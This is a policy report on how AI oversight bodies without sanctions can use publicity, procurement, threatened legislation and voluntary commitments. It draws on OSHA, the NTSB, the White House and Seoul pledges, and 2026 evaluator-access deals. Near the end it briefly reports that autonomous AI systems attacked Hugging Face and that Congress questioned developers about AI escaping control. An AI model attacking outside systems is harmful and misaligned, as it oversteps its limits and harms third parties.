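# Informal levers available to AI oversight bodies that cannot impose sanctions

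## The enforcement pyramid and what can replace its top

Governments have set up public bodies to examine the companies that develop artificial intelligence, or the models those companies build. Some of these oversight bodies can impose sanctions, such as a fine, a ban or the loss of a licence. Many cannot, and a company that declines to deal with them breaks no law. This lack of power matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because outsiders can learn little about an unreleased model without the developer's help.

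A body without sanctions can ask a developer for access to a model, test the model, advise the developer on what to fix, publish its findings, and refer the matter to someone with binding powers. It cannot compel access, order a developer to delay a release, or punish a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government's technology department, tests frontier models with access that developers grant by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements.

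An AI oversight body that cannot impose sanctions depends on levers to get what it asks for. A lever is anything that makes refusal worse for a developer or cooperation more worthwhile. Some levers draw on a backstop, a binding power that often belongs to another body and can be used if voluntary cooperation fails. According to a well-known argument, persuasion achieves little unless it is backed by the threat of something severe. The argument is more than thirty years old and comes from the study of nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies.

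### Persuasion with a penalty in the background

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) takes up an old dispute among regulators over whether companies obey only when they fear punishment or whether most will do the right thing if an inspector explains it to them. The book's fieldwork, mostly interviews with executives and long periods of watching inspections, suggested that each view was true of some people, and that both were often true of the same person at different times.

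*Responsive Regulation* proposes an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at its wide base and the severest sanction at its top. The regulator starts by talking to the company, whatever it suspects. If the company refuses or stalls, the regulator moves up a level. In the book's example, the levels after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence to operate, and permanent loss of the licence. As soon as the company reforms, the regulator moves back down and treats it as cooperative again.

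The pattern comes from game theory. John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from cooperating but each can gain more in a single round by cheating. When the same players meet repeatedly, tit-for-tat often does best. This strategy cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Ayres and Braithwaite added that it also suits companies that are not calculating. An executive who takes pride in obeying the law resents an inspector who treats her as a crook, and may stop trying to comply. Persuasion also takes fewer resources than prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that a mining inspectorate that prosecutes first will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

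The severe sanction at the top of the pyramid makes stalling less attractive to companies. Without it, a rational firm may hold off even when compliance would be worth its cost, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. A regulator that can keep escalating removes that advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore argue that the higher the pyramid goes, the more daily business is handled at its base and the less often the regulator needs the top. They also warn against relying on one enormous sanction with nothing beneath it. For example, television stations know that a regulator whose only power is to take them off the air will hardly ever dare to use it.

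The evidence for all this was suggestive at best. Among 96 Australian regulatory agencies, a cluster had enormous powers but almost no record of using them. The book calls these agencies "benign big guns". The central bank, for instance, could take over other banks but got its way by quiet persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than the rest. They also repeat Chester Bowles's guess, based on his work on American price controls in the Second World War, that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the remaining 75% will obey as long as the threat to the evaders is credible.

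A regulator can partly make up for weak sanctions by seeming more powerful than it is. British water pollution inspectors, whom Keith Hawkins studied in the 1980s, could threaten only trivial fines, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and the bad press that would follow. Such a bluff works only if the company is unsure what the regulator can do. It probably would not work for an AI testing institute, because a frontier developer's lawyers know the exact limits of the institute's powers.

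A second pyramid in the same book, which applies to whole industries, is more promising for such an institute. Government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that goes badly, government moves to more intrusive arrangements, ending in detailed rules with mandatory punishment. The threat here is new law, so an oversight body can benefit from it without any power of its own, as long as the industry believes the legislature might act. Researchers call this effect the shadow of hierarchy.

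### How much the top matters

*The "Compliance" Trap* (Parker 2006) examines how the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which had deliberately set out to follow the theory, pursued price-fixing cartels between 1997 and 2003. It draws on interviews with officials, business people and lawyers, and on four case studies. The fines were too small to deter. Estimated profits were more than twice the penalties in a cartel of electrical transformer makers, and more than fifty times the penalties in one among fire-protection firms. To compensate, the Commission used publicity, the expense and distraction of long investigations, and public statements that price-fixing was morally wrong and ought to be a crime.

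It worked in the sense that companies settled. An insider at the freight company TNT told Parker that the weekly newspaper stories, and the bad feeling they caused among investors, may have mattered more than the cost of the litigation. But executives who saw a settlement as a commercial deal resented the moral lecture that came with it, and large companies complained to ministers about the Commission and its chairman, Allan Fels. The government then gave Fels a shorter final term than was customary, did not reappoint his deputy, and later chose a successor whom business found more acceptable. The link between the lobbying and the appointments is plausible but partly inferred.

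Parker calls this the compliance trap. A regulator that lacks political support for its view of what is wrong can treat companies leniently and change nothing, or enforce strictly and have its powers or leaders attacked. It cannot escape through skill, because only politicians and the public can supply the missing support. The objection applies even more strongly to a body with no sanctions. The Australian Commission had a statute and could take companies to court. An AI oversight body that relies on publicity would be using one of the tools that provoked the backlash, with little more than its budget and a minister's goodwill to protect it. Parker still wanted regulators to have high fines and criminal penalties available, mainly because these mark an offence as serious and so strengthen persuasion at the lower levels of the pyramid.

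Formal sanctions do not guarantee a usable top to the pyramid either. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) lists reasons why fines fail to deter corporations. Political forces may protect companies that seem important, bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, well-funded companies can make enforcement too expensive for a poorer government, and responsibility inside a large firm is so diffuse that it is hard to hold anyone accountable. Frontier developers could easily have political protection, ample funds, or both.

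Evidence from environmental law is more encouraging. The Harrington paradox is named after Winston Harrington, who published a model of it in 1988. *Regulatory Dealing* describes it as three facts about the US Environmental Protection Agency: the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, the firms it does pursue face an expected penalty that is small compared with the cost of complying, and firms still comply a significant portion of the time. Harrington's explanation was that a firm with a violation on its record can expect closer attention afterwards, so even a small fine brings the prospect of worse treatment later. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes a different mechanism, in which the agency tolerates some violations in order to get better compliance elsewhere. An oversight body that cannot impose fines can still do a little of both by keeping records and bargaining.

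The European Union's carbon market shows a similar pattern. Non-compliance has been only about 1–3%, and differences in expected fines account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Naming and shaming has had little discernible effect either, which gives little reason to expect publicity to work where fines do not.

The paradox is weaker evidence than it first appears. In Norway it largely disappears, because minor environmental violations go unpunished and are common, while serious ones carry a credible threat of harsh punishment and are rarer, much as ordinary deterrence would predict. All of these cases also involved a law with some penalty for breaking it, and the same is true of taxation. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes the idea that a legitimate authority can mostly win compliance without using coercion at the top of the pyramid, but the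 taxpayers in her account know that the coercive power exists. High compliance where penalties are rare is therefore some evidence of how small the top can be, but much weaker evidence of what happens without one.

### Borrowing power from others

If an oversight body cannot impose sanctions itself, others might supply the top of the pyramid. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky developed this idea in a 1998 book on environmental policy, and *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) restates it. This version of the pyramid has three faces, one each for government, industry self-regulation, and outside parties such as customers, insurers, investors and campaign groups. Pressure can escalate on any face, and it can start on one and continue on another.

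The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from well-managed forests, is their example of escalation without the state. Its ultimate threat is that consumers will stop buying. They also describe laws that make companies disclose their toxic emissions and leave it to investors, insurers and environmental groups to act on the figures. An AI testing body that publishes its results also hopes that outsiders will act on them, but it cannot make the developer disclose anything.

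Gunningham and Sinclair's most detailed case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after a near-meltdown at one of its plants. The institute relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly pointed letters, and they rate it among the most effective schemes of self-regulation anywhere. But some plants did not respond. After five years of frustration, the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that could shut a plant down, and Gunningham and Sinclair credit the scheme's ultimate success to that "gorilla in the closet". I think this is the most informative case in the literature for an AI oversight body, and it is evidence against the hope that outside pressure can entirely replace the top of the pyramid.

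Gunningham and Sinclair acknowledge that sometimes only mild pressure and a drastic step are available, with nothing in between. They also identify two situations in which gradual escalation is a mistake even where it is possible: when the danger is imminent and irreversible or catastrophic, and when the regulator has only one chance to influence the decision. Both can arise with frontier AI. For example, a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, after publishing them.

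In a later working paper, *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (2005; journal version 2006), John Braithwaite asked how a regulator in a poor country could escalate with few staff and little money. He proposed that it enlist partners. The regulator first leaves an industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it brings in a couple of outside organisations, then a couple more each time the existing group fails. He imagines a local human rights group that begins by naming an abuser on its own, then adds allies such as Human Rights Watch, foreign embassies, United Nations agencies and investigative journalists.

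Braithwaite illustrates his proposed strategy with examples but presents much of it as hypotheses for later research. He also concedes that responsive regulation still requires a severe sanction at the top of the pyramid. Only organisations with enough connections can escalate by enlisting partners, and companies can do the same by calling on friendly ministries and trade associations. An AI oversight body's partners also have their own purposes. A testing institute that passes a finding to a defence ministry or a newspaper does not control how it is used. The partner may do nothing, or may punish a developer that cooperated.

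### What refusal costs a developer

A rough calculation helps to compare such different threats. Take a developer that cares only about money. Let *c* be the cost of complying with a request and *L* the loss if somebody uses the lever. Let *p* be the chance of that loss after a refusal, and *q* the chance of it even though the developer complied. Refusing costs *p* × *L* on average. Complying costs *c*, plus *q* × *L*. The developer therefore complies when

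*c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*

A threat works only if the developer believes that refusing will probably bring a loss and that complying will avert it. A loss that falls equally on cooperative and uncooperative companies gives nobody a reason to cooperate, however large it is.

Suppose complying costs the developer $100 million and its annual revenue is $50 billion. If a $200 million government contract is at stake, complying is cheaper on average only if refusal raises the chance of losing the contract by more than 50 percentage points. A fine of 3% of revenue, the rate in the EU's AI Act, would be $1.5 billion, so refusal would have to raise the chance of being fined by only about 7 points.

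The $200 million contract figure overstates the deterrent, because a company that loses a contract loses the profit on it but saves the cost of the work. If the profit were $50 million, no probability of losing the contract would be high enough to deter refusal. An order that cost the developer a quarter of its annual revenue, $12.5 billion, would deter refusal even if refusing made the order just 0.8 percentage points more likely. But as with the television licence, the larger the loss, the harder it is to believe that anyone will inflict it. The deterrent is also weaker if the government drops suppliers for reasons unrelated to their conduct. If a refusing company has a 60% chance of losing the $200 million contract and a complying one has a 50% chance, refusing adds only $20 million to the expected loss.

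The inequality leaves out some things that may matter more than money. One is staff opinion. Researchers can resign or complain in public, and a developer may cooperate partly to keep them. Ayres and Braithwaite describe mine safety directors who quietly steered inspectors towards hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. Another is sincere concern for safety. The same fieldwork found nursing homes that took costly steps to comply when refusing carried almost no legal risk. The inequality also leaves out timing. A fine three years away matters less to a developer than a launch next month, and a developer that expects to comply eventually may still gain by stalling.

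### Four levers and what to ask of them

Four candidates might take the place of the missing sanction:

- Publicity, where an oversight body or someone it informs makes a refusal or a bad test result known, and the developer risks its standing with customers, investors and staff.
- Government purchasing, where public agencies make contracts depend on a developer's conduct.
- The threat of new law, where companies cooperate in the hope of heading off binding rules.
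- The fines behind the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (the EU's term for models that can perform many different tasks), where signing is voluntary but the legal duties underneath are not.

The same four questions apply to each lever. The first is who controls it, because a testing body that has to persuade a minister, a newspaper or a legislature to act has a weaker threat than one that can act alone. The second is how much the developer would lose (*L*). The third is how likely that loss is after refusal (*p*) and after compliance (*q*). The fourth is whether the holder can apply the lever by degrees, since an all-or-nothing threat tends to stay unused.

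The inequality predicts whether a developer will give in to a demand, whether or not the demand is a good one. Publicity can reward a company for passing tests that measure the wrong thing, and a government customer can use a contract to ask for fewer safeguards as easily as for more.

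## Publicity outside AI: workplace safety press releases and accident investigations

Of the four levers, publicity requires the least from an oversight body, which needs only a finding and somewhere to publish it. The evidence from Australian cartels and the EU's carbon market conflicted, and neither case could separate the effect of publicity from everything else happening to the companies. Research on American workplace safety comes much closer to isolating that effect.

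### A press release for every large fine

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects workplaces and penalises employers that break safety rules. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied what happened when OSHA began to name the worst offenders. According to an earlier draft, Johnson (2017), OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of the 8 million workplaces under their rules in 2016, and a few years earlier the average inspection had led to only about $4,600 in penalties.

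In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About one inspection in a hundred led to penalties that high. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called this "regulation by shaming".

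Companies that got bad press had broken more rules to begin with than companies that did not, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Comparing plants just above and just below the cut-off avoids this problem, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is much like a plant with a $39,000 penalty, and the difference may come down to how strict the inspector was. OSHA never announced the cut-off, so employers could not aim to stay below it, and Johnson found no sign that inspectors were nudging penalties to one side. If workplaces near the $41,000 plant then behave better than workplaces near the $39,000 plant, the press release is the likely cause.

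Johnson looked at workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of the penalised one, and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. Neighbours of plants just above the cut-off had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, according to the final figures in Johnson's *Online Appendix*. But OSHA did not follow its own rule closely, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3.

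The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 0.4 violations to nearly all of them. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 36% for neighbours within 10 km and 30% within 50 km. In the 2017 draft, workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were. The same draft reports that inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalisations were 47% rarer among the neighbours of plants above the cut-off, so employers were probably fixing real dangers and not just paperwork.

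Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. This estimate relies on earlier findings about how much an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace, which a draft of the paper puts at 28–48%. It also depends on the distance over which a press release's effects are counted. The draft counted only neighbouring workplaces within 5 km and estimated at least 40 inspections, while the published paper also counts the smaller improvements farther away. The comparison includes a press release's effect on other workplaces, but an inspection's effect only on the workplace inspected. OSHA also cannot stop inspecting, since every release begins with an inspection that found something serious.

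### What the employers feared

Employers might have improved because they feared the publicity, or because news of a large fine reminded them that OSHA existed. An AI oversight body that cannot impose sanctions could hope to copy only the first effect.

Johnson argues that the publicity itself mattered more than what employers learned about OSHA's enforcement priorities. The kinds of violation described in the press release and all other kinds each fell by 0.22 per inspection, whereas learning should mainly have reduced the publicised kinds. However, the publicised kinds fell further in percentage terms (about 25% against 15%) because they were less common initially, so employers may also have learned from the press release.

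The role of unions is better evidence. A press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at other workplaces within 10 km where unions were strong, but had no effect where they were weak, although OSHA had the same powers in both places. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers, who can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Alternatively, organised workers may be better at calling in inspectors, which would make OSHA itself more threatening where unions are strong.

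Customers sometimes reacted too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reports that a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Johnson also recalls a former OSHA head saying that company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

However, nobody has tested the effect of this kind of publicity without fines. Every employer in the study knew that OSHA could penalise it, and most of the releases announced that OSHA had just penalised a nearby employer.

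### A board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, determines their causes and recommends changes. It cannot require anyone to adopt its recommendations or fine those who don't. Many of its recommendations go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that writes binding rules for aviation.

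Under the statute in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to each of the Board's recommendations within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The department is free to refuse, but the Secretary must give reasons for anything it refuses and a timetable for anything it adopts. PolicyRisk's summary of the law adds that the Secretary must report on unfinished and refused recommendations and explain any missed deadlines. The Board then has 90 days to send its comments to the Senate and House committees responsible for transport, according to FindLaw's *49 U.S.C. § 1135*.

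The NTSB tracks its recommendations publicly and rates the replies as acceptable or unacceptable. In 2019 it counted more than 14,900 recommendations since its creation in 1967. Recipients had acted favourably on more than 80% of them, and about 1,200 were open at any one time. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008.

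This is a remarkable record for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it probably overstates the Board's influence. The Board decides which responses are acceptable, and it can favor recommendations that recipients are likely to accept. Some recipients would have acted after a crash anyway. The rate also counts a small change to a training manual the same as new equipment in thousands of cockpits.

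The Board had less success with a costly recommendation. It had already been urging the use of ADS-B In, equipment that picks up the positions other aircraft broadcast and can warn a pilot of a possible collision, for years when a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport (DCA) in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. The Board and the FAA still disagreed after the crash. *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Board rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable, including the FAA's position on requiring ADS-B In.

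In July the Board pressed the House and Senate to reconcile their competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On 7 December four congressional committees reached a final agreement on the ROTOR Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*). The deal, which still had to become law, would require aircraft to have the equipment by 2031 (Blair, 2026, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*).

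The Board's years of public argument had not persuaded the regulator to act, but they meant that a detailed proposal was ready when Congress wanted one. A fatal accident and the prospect of legislation persuaded the regulator. That is a discouraging precedent for AI, because testing a model before release is meant to allow action before an accident. Like the American nuclear industry's institute, which needed a regulator to deal with plants that ignored its letters, the Safety Board depends on bodies with binding powers. The FAA can bind airlines, and Congress can bind the FAA.

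### The case against official shaming

Publicity can badly hurt a company that has done nothing wrong, and the company usually has nowhere to appeal. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses OSHA of punishing employers before a judge had heard their cases. OSHA only proposes penalties, which employers can contest, but it presented the allegations as established facts in its press releases. In one release, OSHA accused an employer of "blatant disregard" of the rules over paperwork violations, and years later a court dismissed all the charges. In others, it called violations "egregious", a label employers have no legal way to challenge, or blamed customers who had received no citation.

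The article is openly hostile to OSHA, and its examples are hard to check because it disguises the companies' names. It accepts that shaming may well work, but objects that Congress authorised only financial penalties and court orders. Johnson's results cannot resolve this objection, because a press release may frighten neighbouring employers just as much when the company it names is innocent.

The worry is an old one. In *Adverse Agency Publicity* (1973), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, proposed several safeguards:

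- Agencies should stick to accurate facts and avoid disparaging language.
- If a claim is still only an allegation, the agency should say so prominently.
- Where practicable, the company should get advance notice and time to prepare a response.
- If the agency turns out to be wrong and the company asks for a correction, the agency should publish it in the same way as the original claim.

ACUS allowed agencies to warn the public immediately of a serious danger, but recommended first giving the company a chance to stop if stopping at once would remove the danger. Few agencies took the advice. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era*, Cortez (2011) found that most still had not adopted any standards, while financial markets had become quicker to react to bad news. He proposed that courts review agencies' adverse publicity for abuse of discretion.

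A regulator that ignores these concerns can lose the political argument. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed a new test that would let it name more of the firms it was investigating, and name them earlier. A House of Lords committee found the regulator's case unconvincing, according to UK Parliament's *Lords report concludes that naming and shaming is not the way to regulate* (2025). In June 2025 the regulator dropped the new test and kept its old one, which allows such announcements only in exceptional circumstances, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *FCA policy statement on finalised ENFG for the publication of enforcement measures* (2025). The regulator had proposed to publicise investigations before it had findings, which is harder to defend than publishing the results of a completed investigation.

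Accurate wording and a chance to fix the problem before publication also give companies a reason to cooperate, whereas a careless publisher may embarrass cooperative companies as often as uncooperative ones. However, advance notice gives a large company time to lobby ministers or get its own version into the newspapers first.

### How much of this carries over to frontier AI

The two cases suggest that publicity works when there is a clear finding, an audience that can punish the company, peer companies that see what happened, and a publisher the company cannot silence. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

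OSHA's findings were clear because written rules defined a violation and the penalty quantified it. Test results for AI models are easier to dispute because a model may refuse a dangerous request in one wording and answer it in another, and because there is less agreement about what counts as a failure. Some facts about a developer are much harder to dispute, such as whether it refused to allow testing or broke a public promise.

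A bigger difficulty is that the audience may not react. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they have little reason to switch over weapons risks, which they cannot easily judge and which mostly threaten other people. Large corporate customers may be more sensitive, as Starbucks was, because they have reputations to protect. The closest match to Johnson's unionised workers is probably a developer's research staff, who are scarce, well informed and able to find work elsewhere easily. But the factory workers were worried about their own injuries, whereas researchers may own shares that lose value when their employer looks bad.

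Nobody has measured how much a critical safety report costs a frontier developer, so any figure is a guess. If such a report would cost the developer in the earlier example $500 million, or 1% of its revenue, the developer would comply with the $100 million request as long as refusing raised the chance of publication by more than 20 percentage points.

OSHA's releases were powerful because each one could influence many similar workplaces. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so most of the benefit would have to come from changes at the company named, where Johnson's evidence is weaker. Publicised plants had about 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections, but when he left out inspections that followed complaints, referrals or accidents, the estimate shrank to 0.6, which could easily be chance. Frontier developers do watch one another closely, so news of one company's failure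 would certainly reach the others. But they already get constant press coverage, and one more critical story may not stand out.

The publisher's independence may be the hardest condition to meet. OSHA can inspect a workplace over the owner's objection, with a warrant if necessary, and an airline cannot keep the Safety Board away from a crash. An AI testing body that depends on voluntary access may lose that access if it publishes something damaging, and the developer knows this. Its position is stronger if it announces in advance that it will name every developer that refuses testing. Publishing a refusal requires no access, the refusal is easy to verify, and a developer can avoid the embarrassment by agreeing to be tested.

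## Public promises: the White House and Seoul commitments

Once a company has publicly promised to do something, its critics only have to show that it failed to do it, instead of arguing that it should. A journalist or a member of parliament can show this without access to the model or technical training, and an oversight body can do so without having to defend its own view of what is safe.

In the inequality, a promise increases *p* − *q*, the amount by which refusing raises the chance of a loss. Take the developer that would lose $500 million from a damaging story and would have to spend $100 million to avoid it. If it had never promised a safety report, withholding one might raise the chance of the story by 5 percentage points. The expected loss would be $25 million, so the developer would withhold the report. If it had promised the report to two governments, the increase might be 30 points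 and the expected loss $150 million, so it would publish. These figures are invented. A promise probably increases *L* less, because it cannot make customers care about safety reports, although some may mind a broken promise more than a missing report.

Public promises create risk only for the companies that make them. A developer can limit that risk by not signing, or by signing a commitment so vague that nobody can prove a breach.

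### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. According to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

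The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could do and how they had tested them, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

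The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then available. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to companies well behind the frontier.

In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, the companies say they intend to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Fortune (2023) described the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, was skeptical, saying many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges.

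The second set of promises was more international. The UK government published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies made the commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

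The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks that explain how they measure the risks of their most capable models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, as Total Telecom reported. This is the strictest promise in either document and probably the hardest to check, because the company itself decides whether it has mitigated a risk. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but the company can rewrite it. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can change the framework and then comply with the new version. Several US states have since required such frameworks by law, which makes them harder to abandon.

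### Scoring sixteen companies

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, uses public documents to score how well the companies kept them up to the end of 2024.

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own publications showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of judgements, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

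The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed in September.

Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Inflection's result supports this, because the company signed in July with the first group but scored only 37%, no better than Palantir or Scale AI. The other six early signatories, which had the highest scores of all, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The type of company seems to have mattered more than when it signed.

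The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%, according to the paper's abstract (the results section gives 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the individual scores). Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish proof.

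Some of the high scores are equally misleading. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full credit. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since listing capabilities helps promote a product. For an oversight body, the most relevant score in the study is the one for sharing non-public information with the government. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, could show that they did this, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

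The two scorers used the same rubric but initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements. They attributed much of this to the vague wording of the commitments, such as "advancing privacy", which could mean nearly anything. If two careful researchers cannot agree on whether a company kept a commitment, the company can easily dispute an accusation that it did not.

The scores also cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months saying what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge this. Scorecards can still help campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kogen of an older ranking of technology and telecommunications companies. The study drew on interviews with 11 companies and 14 campaign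 groups, and found that the ranking gave social movements clear, newsworthy information to use.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made at the White House and at an international summit.

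Google published a model card almost a month after releasing the model. According to a timeline by PauseAI, an activist group, the first version did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that external testers had examined the model, but did not name them. It published further technical reports up to June without naming the testers or saying whether any government had taken part, although the Seoul signatories had promised to disclose this.

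In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter published by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, Fortune reported. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and complained that the card was minimal. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned that if leading companies treated such promises as optional, it could lead to a dangerous race to deploy more powerful AI without proper safeguards, according to TIME. The lawmakers asked Google to set a specific timeline for its future safety reports.

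Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. The lawmakers had complained that Google would not confirm whether the institute was involved, and Google now confirmed that it was. The company also acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it to the public. Most of the argument was about the late document, but late access to the model is a more serious problem for a body that wants to find dangers before release.

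PauseAI's charges against Google show that the wording of a promise affects how firmly a company can be accused of breaking it. PauseAI accused Google of explicitly violating its commitment to disclose government involvement, but of violating only the spirit of another commitment by publishing its report late. That commitment set no clear deadline, and Google had first released the model as a preview, which left room to argue about when the report was due.

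The public pressure may have led Google to publish the model card sooner, though Google might have published it anyway. The pressure probably also helped to get the institute named. All of Google's disclosures came after the launch, too late to affect the decision to release the model. A promise with a deadline, such as a safety report on the day of release, would have given critics a stronger case and Google a reason to finish the paperwork before launch.

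### Opening the doors to evaluators

The best evidence that reputation can influence frontier developers comes from autumn 2026. That summer, autonomous OpenAI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to providing it whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise within days.

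Anthropic kept its promise quickly. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun to give this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, the research groups Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

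No law obliged either company to do this. Evaluators with this kind of access may see trade secrets or find something embarrassing, so the companies are unlikely to have agreed to it purely for show.

Reputation was only one of the pressures on the two developers. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and had to convince investors that safety problems would not get in the way. Its investor presentation covered safety at length. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 September, a month before the METR announcement, a House committee had questioned both developers about AI systems escaping control, so new law was a real possibility.

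Companies were also granting access before the scandals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The events of the summer seem to have deepened this practice, and Amodei's pledge helped by giving Altman something to match.

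### Who controls publication

For anyone outside the company, access is worth only as much as the evaluator is free to report. The agreements differ in their details:

| Agreement | Who writes the report | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with no Anthropic veto | Information in predefined categories, with Anthropic deciding what falls within them | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether METR thinks they were justified |
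| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said |
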